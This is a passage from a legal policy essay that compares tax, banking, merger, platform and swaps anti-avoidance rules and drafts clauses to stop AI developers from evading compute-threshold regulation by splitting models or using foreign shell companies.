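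Eid thought the majority had turned a tool of interpretation into a power to override the code. She reasoned that Congress made relevance a condition, so it must mean more than failing the two prongs. From the older cases, she concluded that courts had used the doctrine only where the tax provision itself depended on economic reality or motive, through words such as "reorganization", "indebtedness", "owner" or "loss". She then went through Project Soy step by step. The gain was real, since it came from a working telecommunications business, and any taxpayer could choose its corporate form. Only the sale date produced the tax saving, and taxpayers have always chosen when to sell, as in *Cottage Savings*. The government would have taxed the earnings from step 3 had the sale come at the end of the year, so she did not see how they could be artificial on 28 December.

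That is a good argument against the word "artificial", but it does not answer the majority's main point, which is that Congress had paired the deduction with the yearly tax and Project Soy separated them. The majority opinion is weaker on when the doctrine applies. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, objects that the court gave no test for this, which puts at risk any planning that relies on the literal operation of detailed provisions. A court that uses legislative purpose as its test also needs to know that purpose. In this case the court had an unusually clear pair of provisions, and Liberty Global did not contest the trial court's reading of them.

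### Relevance after Patel

Five months before the Tenth Circuit ruled, the Tax Court answered the same question differently. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, owned two small insurance companies that insured his medical businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums. The insurers paid no tax on them because an insurer with yearly premiums of no more than $1.2 million, later $2.2 million, could elect to pay tax only on its investment income. Over four years the businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million. They also kept their commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

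Jones, writing for a court without a dissent, held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from the two prongs, expressly disagreeing with the trial court in *Liberty Global*. To decide relevance, she looked for earlier cases in which courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions, and found a close match in a 1995 decision on an insurer set up by its own customer. Patel failed both prongs. Much of the money had circled back to his own companies, and his assistant had emailed to ask for the maximum the businesses could pay in. The court imposed the 40 percent penalty for 2014 and 2015. For 2014, that comes to about $194,000 on an understatement of $484,420.

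Patel and his wife appealed to the Fifth Circuit in March 2026, according to Lucero's *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ* (2026). In May the Tax Court relied on *Patel* to uphold 40 percent penalties against the owner of a metal-coating business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026). Liberty Global meanwhile asked the Tenth Circuit for a rehearing. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business groups supported the company, arguing that the majority had given the tax authority a blank check to challenge routine transactions. On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused a rehearing by either the original panel or the full court, so the April ruling stands. Only Eid and two colleagues, Harris Hartz and Timothy Tymkovich, had voted for a rehearing, and her dissent cited *Patel* in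 support. The Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's case, so a company's location can determine which version of relevance applies to it.

Neither version would transfer easily to an AI statute. *Patel* requires earlier cases on similar transactions, and an AI regulator would start with none. *Liberty Global* requires a legislative purpose, and the purpose of the state AI laws is open to argument. A legislature that borrowed the doctrine would have to define for itself when the doctrine is relevant.

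In *Patel*, the court treated premiums set close to the statutory ceiling as evidence of purpose. That does not make a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under a compute threshold, suspicious in itself. Patel pushed his premiums up towards the ceiling, for insurance he hardly needed, because each extra dollar brought a deduction. A developer that stops short of a threshold gives up compute it would otherwise have used.

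### Where a transaction begins and ends

Section 7701(o) defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions but has no rule for deciding where the series starts or stops. Courts may join steps together or separate them, according to the House committee report quoted in Tax Notes' *IRS Issues More Guidance on Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*. In a deal with real business aims, for example, a court may separate out an unrelated item that serves only to avoid tax and deny the benefit of that item alone. According to The Tax Adviser, the tax authority's guidance also treats linked steps with a common objective as one transaction, but allows it to isolate a tax-motivated step that the non-tax objective did not require.

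Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) identifies careful definition of the transaction's scope as a main lesson of *Liberty Global*. The choice of scope decided the case, and the courts in effect used two. They looked at all four steps together to decide whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant, because each step alone resembled an ordinary business choice. They looked at only the first three to decide whether there was economic substance. The fourth step was a sale with a real gain, so if the courts had included it in that test, Liberty Global could have argued that the project as a whole changed its economic position. The company did argue that the doctrine must apply to all the steps or none, but the Tenth Circuit refused to consider the argument because the company raised it too late.

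Case 1 has the same problem. The whole project of building and selling a model has an obvious commercial purpose, so it passes if it is treated as the transaction. If the transaction is only the decision to cancel the last 2.5 × 10^25 operations, its sole purpose is to avoid the law, and it fails the second prong even if it has a real effect on the model. A regulator who could choose between these definitions afterwards could reach either result. An AI clause should at least make the regulator identify the steps it relies on and the arrangement it is comparing them with before it makes a finding.

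### Three general anti-abuse rules

Other tax systems have put their standards into general clauses that cover whole taxes. The British, European and Canadian rules begin with nearly the same purpose test, but their second tests differ.

The United Kingdom's rule, in Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, has two tests. The first is whether obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. Under the second, the "double reasonableness" test, an arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if other people could reasonably defend it, so the rule catches only plain abuse. Under the statute, relevant circumstances include the policy behind the provisions, any "contrived or abnormal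 steps", and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law.

Before applying the rule, the tax authority must refer the arrangement to an advisory panel of people from outside the authority. Three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. The opinion is not binding, but a court or tribunal must take it into account. The tax authority has the burden of showing abuse. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses can also owe a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage.

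Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, adopted in 2016, requires member states to ignore certain arrangements when they calculate corporate tax. It applies when a main purpose of the arrangement was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law, and the arrangement is not "genuine". An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The article does not provide for a panel or a penalty.

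Canada has had a general anti-abuse rule since 1988, in section 245 of its Income Tax Act, and Parliament strengthened it in June 2024. The rule used to exempt a transaction whose primary purpose was something other than a tax benefit, but it can now apply if the benefit was one of the main purposes. The government must still show that the transaction misused or abused the tax provisions. Under the amendments, a significant lack of economic substance "tends to indicate" abuse without proving it. Signs that a transaction lacks economic substance include that it barely changed the taxpayer's opportunity for profit and risk of loss, that the expected tax benefit exceeded the expected non-tax return, and that its purpose was almost entirely to obtain the tax benefit. Parliament also added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction.

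| | US section 7701(o) | UK Finance Act 2013 | EU Article 6 | Canada section 245 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | The doctrine is "relevant" | Tax advantage is a main purpose | Tax advantage is a main purpose and defeats the law's purpose | Tax benefit is a main purpose |
| Second test | A meaningful change of position and a substantial non-tax purpose | Nobody could reasonably regard the conduct as reasonable | No valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality | Misuse or abuse, which a lack of economic substance tends to indicate |
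| Penalty | 20% of the underpayment, 40% if undisclosed | 60% of the advantage | None in the article | 25% of the benefit, none if disclosed |

The rules treat mixed motives in opposite ways. Under the American wording, a taxpayer with a substantial non-tax purpose satisfies the purpose prong, even if tax mattered too. Under the other three, an arrangement comes under scrutiny if gaining a tax advantage was one of its main purposes, even if it also had legitimate ones. The second test then separates acceptable planning from abuse.

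*Deans Knight* (2023), a Canadian case, shows how a general anti-abuse rule can override a bright-line test. Investors wanted to use a company's past losses to offset the profits of a new business. The statute forbade this once someone acquired control of the company, which essentially meant a majority of the votes. The investors stayed below a majority but obtained much the same power by contract. The Supreme Court of Canada found this abusive, reasoning that a precise test does not always express the full purpose of the rule that contains it. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, partly because Parliament had chosen the voting test for its certainty. A developer that trained a model with just under 10^26 operations would make the same argument.

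### A meaningful change of position for a model

In tax, a taxpayer's position is its wealth and its exposure to gain and loss. A model has no direct equivalent, but an arrangement can be compared with the direct alternative, in which the developer openly trains the model itself and releases it. The arrangement changes the developer's position meaningfully if it leaves the developer with a noticeably less capable model, less control over the model's use, or a different share of the model's costs and revenue. The number of operations is not a useful measure of position, because every arrangement to stay below the threshold changes that number or changes who performs the operations.

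By that standard, the foreign company in case 3 closely resembles Averill, the company that lasted six days in 1928. The developer still gets the model it wanted and can use it, and only the trainer's name is different.

Technical routes are harder to test for effect, because they nearly always change something. Distillation lowers the cost of running a model, and extra inference raises it. These changes substantially affect the developer's economic position but don't necessarily reduce the danger to the public. Many of the arrangements that a safety regulator would most want to examine would therefore pass an effect test copied from tax. Regulators have to assess capability separately from the developer's costs.

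Testing for purpose doesn't help either. A tax shelter typically makes no sense without the tax benefit, which is why Liberty Global had to admit that its first three steps had no other purpose. But saving compute makes sense in any legal system, and it can save a developer far more than compliance would cost. The developer would easily pass the American test, which requires the expected profit to be substantial compared with the tax benefit. It would also have a valid commercial reason under Article 6, and the Canadian comparison of returns would favour it.

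A purpose test would also depend heavily on documents. The evidence in *Patel* included years of frank emails, and the evidence in *Liberty Global* included the company's own name for the loophole. In case 1, the motive appears in legal advice, which a regulator would usually have no right to see. Once developers knew about the test, they would explain each decision in terms of cost and speed, often truthfully. Developers that recorded their reasons candidly would then be most at risk.

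British law suggests a more practical question, which is whether the company's conduct was normal. Engineers can often answer that even though they may disagree about why the company acted. Ending a training run early is normal, since developers do it when money runs out or progress slows, but it is abnormal to create a foreign company with no staff or hardware of its own to hold legal title to a run. A panel of engineers could give an opinion on abnormality without determining the company's motive, provided it had seen enough training projects to know what is usual.

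### Whether stopping below the line is compliance

Under a literal reading of section 7701(o)'s two prongs, the developer's decision in case 1 would fail, which is an uncomfortable result. The 3.6 percent rise in prediction error is a real effect, but the developer had no reason to stop except the law.

Suppose a developer cuts a planned training run to 9.5 × 10^25 operations to avoid duties that the legislature attached to training above 10^26. This should not count as abuse, because the developer actually trains less. Someone who gives up smoking because of the tobacco tax has not abused the tax, even if the tax was the only reason. A competitor that never planned to exceed 9.5 × 10^25 could also produce an equally capable model and would owe no duties. Imposing duties on the first developer would make the treatment of two equally capable models depend on a plan that one company had abandoned.

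The opposing argument follows the majority in *Liberty Global*. If the legislature chose 10^26 as a stand-in for dangerous capability, it did not intend a model to escape the rule because its error is 3.6 percent higher, a difference that may have little effect on what the model can do if misused. But the same is true of the competitor's model, so the objection is to the threshold, and the remedy is to change it or add a test of capability.

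Measuring how much the developer gave up would make matters worse. If a clause excused only developers whose error rose by more than the 2 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos count as detectable, case 1 would pass. A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would fail, because its error would rise by only about 1.6 percent, even though its original plan was closer to compliance. A company could also easily defeat such a clause by writing down a smaller plan from the start.

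The developer in case 1 was still arguably a frontier developer from the first day of the run until it changed its mind, because the state definitions cover anyone who has started to train a frontier model and go by the compute that person intends to use. This matters little for the release report, since no frontier model is ever released, but duties that do not depend on a release could apply in the meantime. The developer also has to actually stop training. If it saves the half-finished model and resumes six months later, the state laws add the new operations to the old, and the total crosses the threshold even without an anti-evasion clause.

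### A clause for contrived arrangements

A clause for an AI statute could combine the American comparison of positions with the British idea of an abnormal step:

> (1) An arrangement is abusive if:
>
> (a) it relieves a developer of a duty that this Act would impose on the direct alternative;
>
> (b) it leaves the developer in substantially the same position as the direct alternative would, taking into account what the model can do, who controls its use, and who bears its costs and receives its revenue; and
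>
> (c) it includes a step that nobody could reasonably expect a competent developer to take if this Act did not exist.
>
> (2) The direct alternative is the training and release of the same model by the developer itself.
>
> (3) A developer does not enter into an arrangement merely by using less compute, ending a training run or adopting a more efficient method.
>
> (4) An arrangement may consist of several steps under a common plan. Before making a finding, the regulator must identify the direct alternative and the steps on which the finding relies.
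>
> (5) This Act applies to a developer in an abusive arrangement as if it had chosen the direct alternative.

Subsection (3) serves the same purpose as the word "relevant" in the American statute, and it protects case 1 and the efficient newcomer in case 6. The word "merely" prevents the manoeuvre that Liberty Global tried, which was to use an ordinary step to shield a larger plan. For example, a developer that ends a run and has a shell company continue it has not merely ended a run. Subsection (5) only restores the duties. It leaves open whether the developer should also pay a penalty and whether that should depend on wilfulness.

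The wording covers case 3 as originally described. Coverage becomes doubtful if the foreign company has its own engineers, or if electricity is much cheaper where it trains, because a developer indifferent to the law might then have made the same choice. The wording probably misses case 4, since large firms fund small AI companies for many ordinary reasons and nothing in that step looks abnormal. It also misses the distilled student in case 5, because the direct alternative is to train and release that same student, which takes 4 × 10^25 operations and triggers no release duties. If the clause compared the student with the teacher instead, the developer could argue that the student is weaker and cheaper to run, so its position is not substantially the same.

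Subsection (1)(c) has another weakness, which is less serious in tax law. British advisers can compare a scheme with long-established commercial practice, but AI training methods change every few months. A step that looks contrived one year may be standard the next, and a regulator's first panel would have few past projects to consult. In Case 2, the wording fails sooner, at subsection (2), which compares an arrangement with the direct training of "the same model" and has no provision for adding two models together.

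## Stopping a project from being split to stay under a number

A clause written to protect a single threshold can include a rule for adding two models together, which a general clause lacks. American banking law, American merger control and the EU's rules for large online platforms all have clauses against avoiding a threshold, but each requires proof that avoidance was the purpose. Banking law also has a rule that adds transactions together whatever the customer's purpose, and this is the better starting point for case 2.

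### Cash in amounts under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". FFIEC's *Structuring*, guidance from the council that coordinates American bank examiners, quotes a definition that covers any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days. The ban applies even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

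In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report, and it had an employee take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

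Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and meant to avoid it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he did not know structuring was illegal, and it did. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that "willfully" must require more than a purpose of evading reports, because the ban already required that purpose. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

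Ginsburg also thought people might split cash deposits for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she feared a report would lead to a tax audit. Someone else might worry that reports would attract burglars, or want to hide his wealth from a former wife. Ginsburg cited the Stamp Act of 1862, which put a two-cent duty on checks of $20 or more. A careful person could lawfully avoid the duty by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

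The ruling disrupted many prosecutions because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew about the ban. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress responded in September 1994 by removing the wilfulness requirement, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper would now be guilty. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade the report.

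Intent is still hard to prove directly, and investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relied mainly on the pattern of deposits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of the resulting seizures. In 278 cases, the auditors could tell whether the money was linked to crime, and in 252 of those (91 percent) they found no sign that it came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. Agents usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. Fifty-four owners offered a realistic explanation, but in 43 of their cases there was no evidence that anyone had considered it. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 cases where it had established no offence except the alleged structuring.

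The IRS largely stopped such seizures in 2014, and Congress restricted them by law in 2019. Section 5317 of the U.S. Code now allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another offence. Regulators have also warned banks against treating an amount close to the threshold as proof of structuring. FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crimes bureau) and the banking agencies explain in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake as the IRS, because it will usually learn the size of a training run before it learns anything about the developer's motive.

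### An interim owner for a $6.1 billion company

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the American antitrust agencies before a large acquisition and then wait, usually for 30 days. Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), covers any transaction or device that the parties use "for the purpose of avoiding" these duties. The agencies disregard the device and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". In one of the rule's official examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer in five lots on five successive days. Each lot costs $12 million, which is below the filing threshold, but the parties must file because the whole sale is above it.

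The best-known case is Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. After an accounting scandal, Toshiba wanted to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, but by early March it had too little time for the antitrust reviews. The government's complaint, published in the Federal Register under *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019), describes what the companies did next.

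Canon and Toshiba had their law firms set up a new company, MS Holding. Toshiba then divided ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and 100 options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary shares. By 17 March, MS Holding had paid about $900 for all the voting shares, while Canon had paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. Canon then notified the American agencies and waited. In December it exercised the options for about one dollar, and the subsidiary bought out MS Holding at a fixed price.

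None of the March purchases required notification on its own. The government argued that the companies had chosen the structure to avoid the waiting period, so the agencies could ignore that structure and ask who really owned the subsidiary from March onwards. Under the merger rules, that depends on who gains if the business grows in value, who loses if it shrinks, who controls the votes, and who can decide to sell. Canon had paid the full price and carried the risk, while MS Holding had almost nothing to gain or lose because its exit price did not depend on the business's performance.

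The government did not dispute that Toshiba had a real business reason to sell, which was to repair its accounts. In its complaint, it distinguished that reason from the purpose of the sale's unusual structure. *Liberty Global* also turned on whether to judge the whole transaction or only part of it, and the government took the narrower view in both cases. Here it also had good evidence, because the companies admitted that the review periods made an ordinary purchase impossible before the deadline.

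Canon and Toshiba settled, so no court tested the argument. According to the FTC (2019), one of the two American antitrust agencies, each company agreed to pay $2.5 million and set up a compliance programme. Mayer Brown (2019), a law firm, points out that a court could have fined each company more than $6.3 million, and that a seller who helps design such a structure can be liable as well as the buyer.

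The European Commission fined Canon alone €28 million in June 2019, and the EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2022. The Commission treated the March purchase and the later exercise of the options as parts of one acquisition, which Canon had started to carry out before notifying it and getting approval. The Commission therefore did not need a rule against avoidance devices, and Canon's reason for dividing the acquisition did not affect whether it had broken the law.

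The American penalties totaled less than 0.1 percent of the purchase price, and Toshiba got its money on time. A company under similar pressure might reasonably do the same. An AI statute with a maximum penalty of $1 million would have the same weakness, especially if missing a release date would cost the developer far more.

Nvidia's recent deal with Groq, another AI chip company, shows a limit of rule 801.90. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, instead of buying its shares or assets. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that the companies apparently did not file because of this structure. Canon ended up with the whole subsidiary, so the government could compare its scheme with an ordinary purchase. Groq can still license the same technology to others, so it is less clear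 that its deal was a purchase in substance, even if the companies wanted to avoid a review.

### Dividing a platform's users

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could try to avoid the user thresholds by splitting a service with 60 million monthly users into two with 30 million each.

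Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Anti-circumvention*, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services "in order to circumvent the quantitative thresholds", whether by contract, technical design or any other means. The words "in order to" require proof of purpose. The Commission can still designate a company that splits a service as a gatekeeper, but the article adds no fine of its own. The Commission can also demand any information it needs as soon as it suspects a split. An AI regulator would need a similar power, since the developer would hold most of the relevant evidence.

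As of 2026, the Commission does not appear to have based any designation on this ban, and its dealings with Apple suggest that it may seldom need to. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that its App Store was several services. The Commission decided that each was a single service because it did the same job on every device, so it did not have to show that Apple had divided anything to escape the law. In 2024 it also designated the iPad's operating system, which had too few users to meet the threshold, under a separate power to assess a service's importance directly.

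### Adding up without proof of intent

Banks follow a similar reporting rule, which requires no finding about motive and no accusation against the customer. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one, even across branches, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that cash in or cash out exceeds $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report even if he has never heard of the threshold.

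This aggregation rule is easy to apply, but it only combines transactions made on the same business day. Deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are not added together, so only the structuring ban can apply to them. FFIEC tells bank staff to look at the account's history before assuming that such a customer is structuring. The two rules work well together because aggregation handles the simple cases without examining intent, which is harder to judge and only matters for the rest.

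Banks also have to decide when to treat two companies as one customer. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. An AI statute could similarly presume that each model is separate and list the facts that can rebut that presumption.

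Aggregation will include some people who never meant to avoid anything. That is acceptable when they only have to file a form, but it would be harsh if they faced prison or the loss of a year's revenue. If an AI statute adds models together regardless of intent, it should impose only the duties that ordinarily apply above the threshold.

### When two models are one project

In case 2, the two models sold as one product took a combined 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the state laws count each model separately, at 6 × 10^25. Illinois's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, but this does not change the count because it only combines developers, and case 2 has a single developer.

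A ban on intentional splitting would be hard to apply. Neither run is close to the threshold, and the developer could say that two smaller models are cheaper to run or that it wanted one for programming and another for general use. Those may well be its real reasons. Even if an email proved they weren't, the regulator would still have to decide what the substance was. When the government disregarded MS Holding, it was left with a buyer who had paid for a whole company, but a regulator that disregards the developer's reasons is still left with two models. The law therefore needs a rule for adding them together, whether or not the split was intentional.

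The comparison with cash also has a limit. Two deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $18,000, but halving a model's compute raises its prediction error by a factor of 2^0.15, or about 11 percent, under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use. The developer in case 2 therefore loses much more performance than the developer in case 1, where the loss was 3.6 percent, unless the two models recover it by working together. That possibility is the best reason to add their compute, and a clause should test for signs that they do work together.

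Shared training data is a poor sign that two models belong to the same project. Developers reuse data from one model to the next, and competitors train on many of the same web pages. If shared data were enough, nearly everything a company trained would count as one project.

Shared weights are better evidence, but they make the compute harder to add up. Suppose the developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 operations, then trains two copies of it with 2 × 10^25 more each. Each finished model has a count of 6 × 10^25, but the developer performed only 8 × 10^25 operations in total. Adding the two counts gives 1.2 × 10^26, which includes the base twice. If each model's count stays the same and *b* is the compute used for the shared base, the correct total is 1.2 × 10^26 − *b*, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold only when *b* is less than 2 × 10^25.

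A joint sale shows that the developer has one product, but it is weak evidence that the models work as one, because software companies routinely bundle things that have little to do with each other. A router, software that sends each request to one of several models, is stronger evidence, though how strong depends on what the models do. A router that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model saves money without making the product more capable than the expensive model. But if the developer trained one model for biology and another for programming, a router gives the customer much of the range of a larger model. The strongest sign that two models are serving as one is that both work on the same request, as in Harned's mixture of agents.

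### Wording and an innocent developer

A clause based on these signs could read:

> (1) Two or more models count as one model for the compute threshold if:
>
> (a) one developer, or several acting together, trained them under a common plan; and
>
> (b) the developer offers them as a single system.
>
> (2) Models form a single system if more than one of them contributes to answering the same request, or if software divides requests among models that the developer trained for different kinds of task.
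>
> (3) Common training data, staff, hardware or pricing does not by itself make models a single system.
>
> (4) The models' combined compute includes each training operation only once, even if it contributed to more than one model.
>
> (5) Models do not count as one if the developer shows that, for every capability relevant to the risks this Act covers, using them together is not materially better than using one of them alone.
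>
> (6) If a developer divides training among models or offers them separately in order to avoid subsection (1), the regulator may count them as one, subject to subsection (5).

Under this wording, the developer in case 2 is above the threshold if it planned the models together and its product either uses both on the same request or divides requests between two specialists. It is below the threshold if it merely sells two independent models for one price. The regulator needs evidence of a common plan but, except under subsection (6), does not need to know why the developer chose two models. Budgets and bookings of computing time should be easier to find than evidence of a motive, because engineers need them to do the work. The duties would begin when the developer first offers the models as a single system, because until then it may have only two smaller models.

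Suppose a company trains a language model for office work with 7 × 10^25 operations and a video generator with 5 × 10^25, the same total as in case 2. The same engineers train both on the same chips, with some of the same data, and the company sells both in one subscription. FinCEN's signs of a single business, such as common staff and a common address, would all be present, but they show only that one company made both models. A clause based on common data and joint sale would wrongly combine their operations. The proposed wording keeps them separate because no request uses both models and customers choose which one to open.

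The result is less certain if the company later puts both models behind one chat window. Software then divides requests between models trained for different tasks, so subsection (2) applies. The company can answer that it planned the models separately. If a regulator disagrees, the company can use subsection (5) and show that the video generator does not make the language model more useful for tasks such as a cyberattack. That should be easy here, but the company would have to pay for tests it would not otherwise need. A legislature could reduce the burden by accepting a short notice instead, as the export rules did for mid-range chips.

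Subsection (6) covers a developer that sells the two models separately and gives customers the software to join them, if the regulator can prove that the developer did so to avoid the clause. The clause does not cover a customer who combines models from unrelated developers. Someone who joins openly available models, as in Harned's example, may not have trained any model. Adding up training compute works only when one developer, or several acting together, planned the training.

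## Choosing the state of mind and the consequence: the swaps anti-evasion rules

In Case 3, the developer has had a foreign company train a single model, so a rule for adding models together does not help. A drafter must decide what the regulator has to prove about the developer's state of mind, and what the consequence should be if the regulator proves it. American rules on swaps combine these two choices in several ways.

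A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Congress brought swaps under regulation after the financial crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It expected evasion because traders can easily rename a deal or record it in a foreign subsidiary.

Behnam (2020) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding the Cross-Border Application* that much of the swap risk that reached the United States in 2008 had started abroad. Behnam, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, objected to a new rule that ignored certain trades arranged by staff in the United States, because a firm could keep its American staff and treat the trades as belonging to a foreign subsidiary. An AI developer could do much the same with engineers in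 California and a model-training subsidiary registered elsewhere.

### Several rules with different tests

Section 721(c) of the Dodd-Frank Act required the CFTC to define "swap", and the types of firm that deal in swaps, to include transactions and entities "structured to evade" the new law. Section 722(d) applies the swaps law to activity abroad only if the activity has a direct and significant connection with, or effect on, American commerce, or if it breaks the CFTC's anti-evasion rules. One commenter still argued that the agency had no power to make general anti-evasion rules. The CFTC could answer by citing the statute, but an AI regulator without a similar provision would have a weaker answer.

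The CFTC adopted its anti-evasion rules for swaps in 2012. Part of rule 1.3 extends the definition of "swap" to transactions that someone "willfully" structures to evade the swaps law. Rule 1.6 makes it unlawful to conduct activities abroad to willfully evade that law, or to attempt to, and applies the law to those activities.

Parties to certain swaps must use a clearing house, which stands between them and pays if one defaults. Another rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prevention of evasion of the clearing requirement* (Rule 50.10, 2012), forbids anyone to "knowingly or recklessly" evade this requirement or help someone else do so. It also forbids abusing an exemption from clearing, but specifies no state of mind for this.

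| Rule | Conduct | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Structuring a transaction to evade the swaps law | Wilful | The transaction counts as a swap |
| 1.6 | Acting abroad to evade the swaps law, or attempting to | Wilful | The conduct is unlawful and the swaps law applies to it |
| 50.10(a) | Evading the clearing duty, or helping someone to | Knowing or reckless | The conduct is unlawful; a swap dealer faces twice the usual maximum civil penalty |
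| 50.10(b) and (c) | Abusing an exemption from clearing | None stated | The conduct is unlawful |

The difference between "wilful" and "knowing or reckless" can be small. In the release that explained the 2012 rules, the CFTC interpreted "willful" to cover anyone who acts intentionally or with reckless disregard. In *Ratzlaf*, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that the same word required proof that a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. An AI statute that used the word without defining it would leave a court to choose between these meanings.

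The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates swaps based on individual securities, had a similar power to write anti-evasion rules and decided not to use it. These swaps already counted as securities, so the SEC's existing rules against fraud and manipulation applied to them. Similarly, the EU may need an anti-evasion clause less than the American states do because the European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 operations.

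### What the CFTC counts as evasion

Firms and trade bodies asked the CFTC to say clearly what they could safely do. The CFTC refused to draw a bright line because doing so might provide "a roadmap for structuring evasive transactions". For the same reason, it declined to publish contrasting examples of legitimate and evasive conduct like those in the tax authority's manual.

Another commenter proposed that a transaction should count as evasive only if it was unlawful. The CFTC rejected this too. It can already act against an unlawful transaction under whichever rule the transaction breaks. The anti-evasion rules deal with how the parties structured a transaction that may otherwise be lawful, so "evade" in these rules includes much of what a tax lawyer would call avoidance. The CFTC thinks deceit is likely to accompany wilful evasion, but it does not have to prove deceit.

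Form and labels don't settle the matter either. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, agreed that a label could mislead but argued that a contract's written terms are its substance and should be decisive. The CFTC replied that documents are relevant evidence, but that it would look past clever drafting to a transaction's actual substance and purpose. In case 3, this approach would let a regulator look past a contract that names the foreign company as the trainer.

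The CFTC is less clear about mixed motives. It does not treat a transaction as evasive if the parties structured it solely for a legitimate business purpose. It also accepts that firms weigh regulatory costs, so considering how to avoid them does not prove that a firm lacked a legitimate purpose. But if one purpose was to evade the law, the agency "may" find wilful evasion after considering all the facts. SIFMA, a trade body for securities firms, objected that the assurance about sole purposes was of little help because people rarely structure anything for a single purpose. That objection would be at least as strong for AI developers, whose motives are usually mixed.

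A transaction that truly qualifies for an exclusion is not evasive, even if the parties are glad to escape regulation. One example is a forward contract, in which a seller agrees to deliver a physical commodity later. Another is an option on a certificate of deposit, which the statute expressly excludes from the definition of a swap. The CFTC conceded that its anti-evasion rules would not apply to such an option even if someone designed it to escape the law.

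This limit separates case 1 from case 3. In case 1, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations really is below the threshold, just as the option is outside the definition. In case 3, the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the arrangement only disguises who was responsible.

### The other party, and counting toward registration

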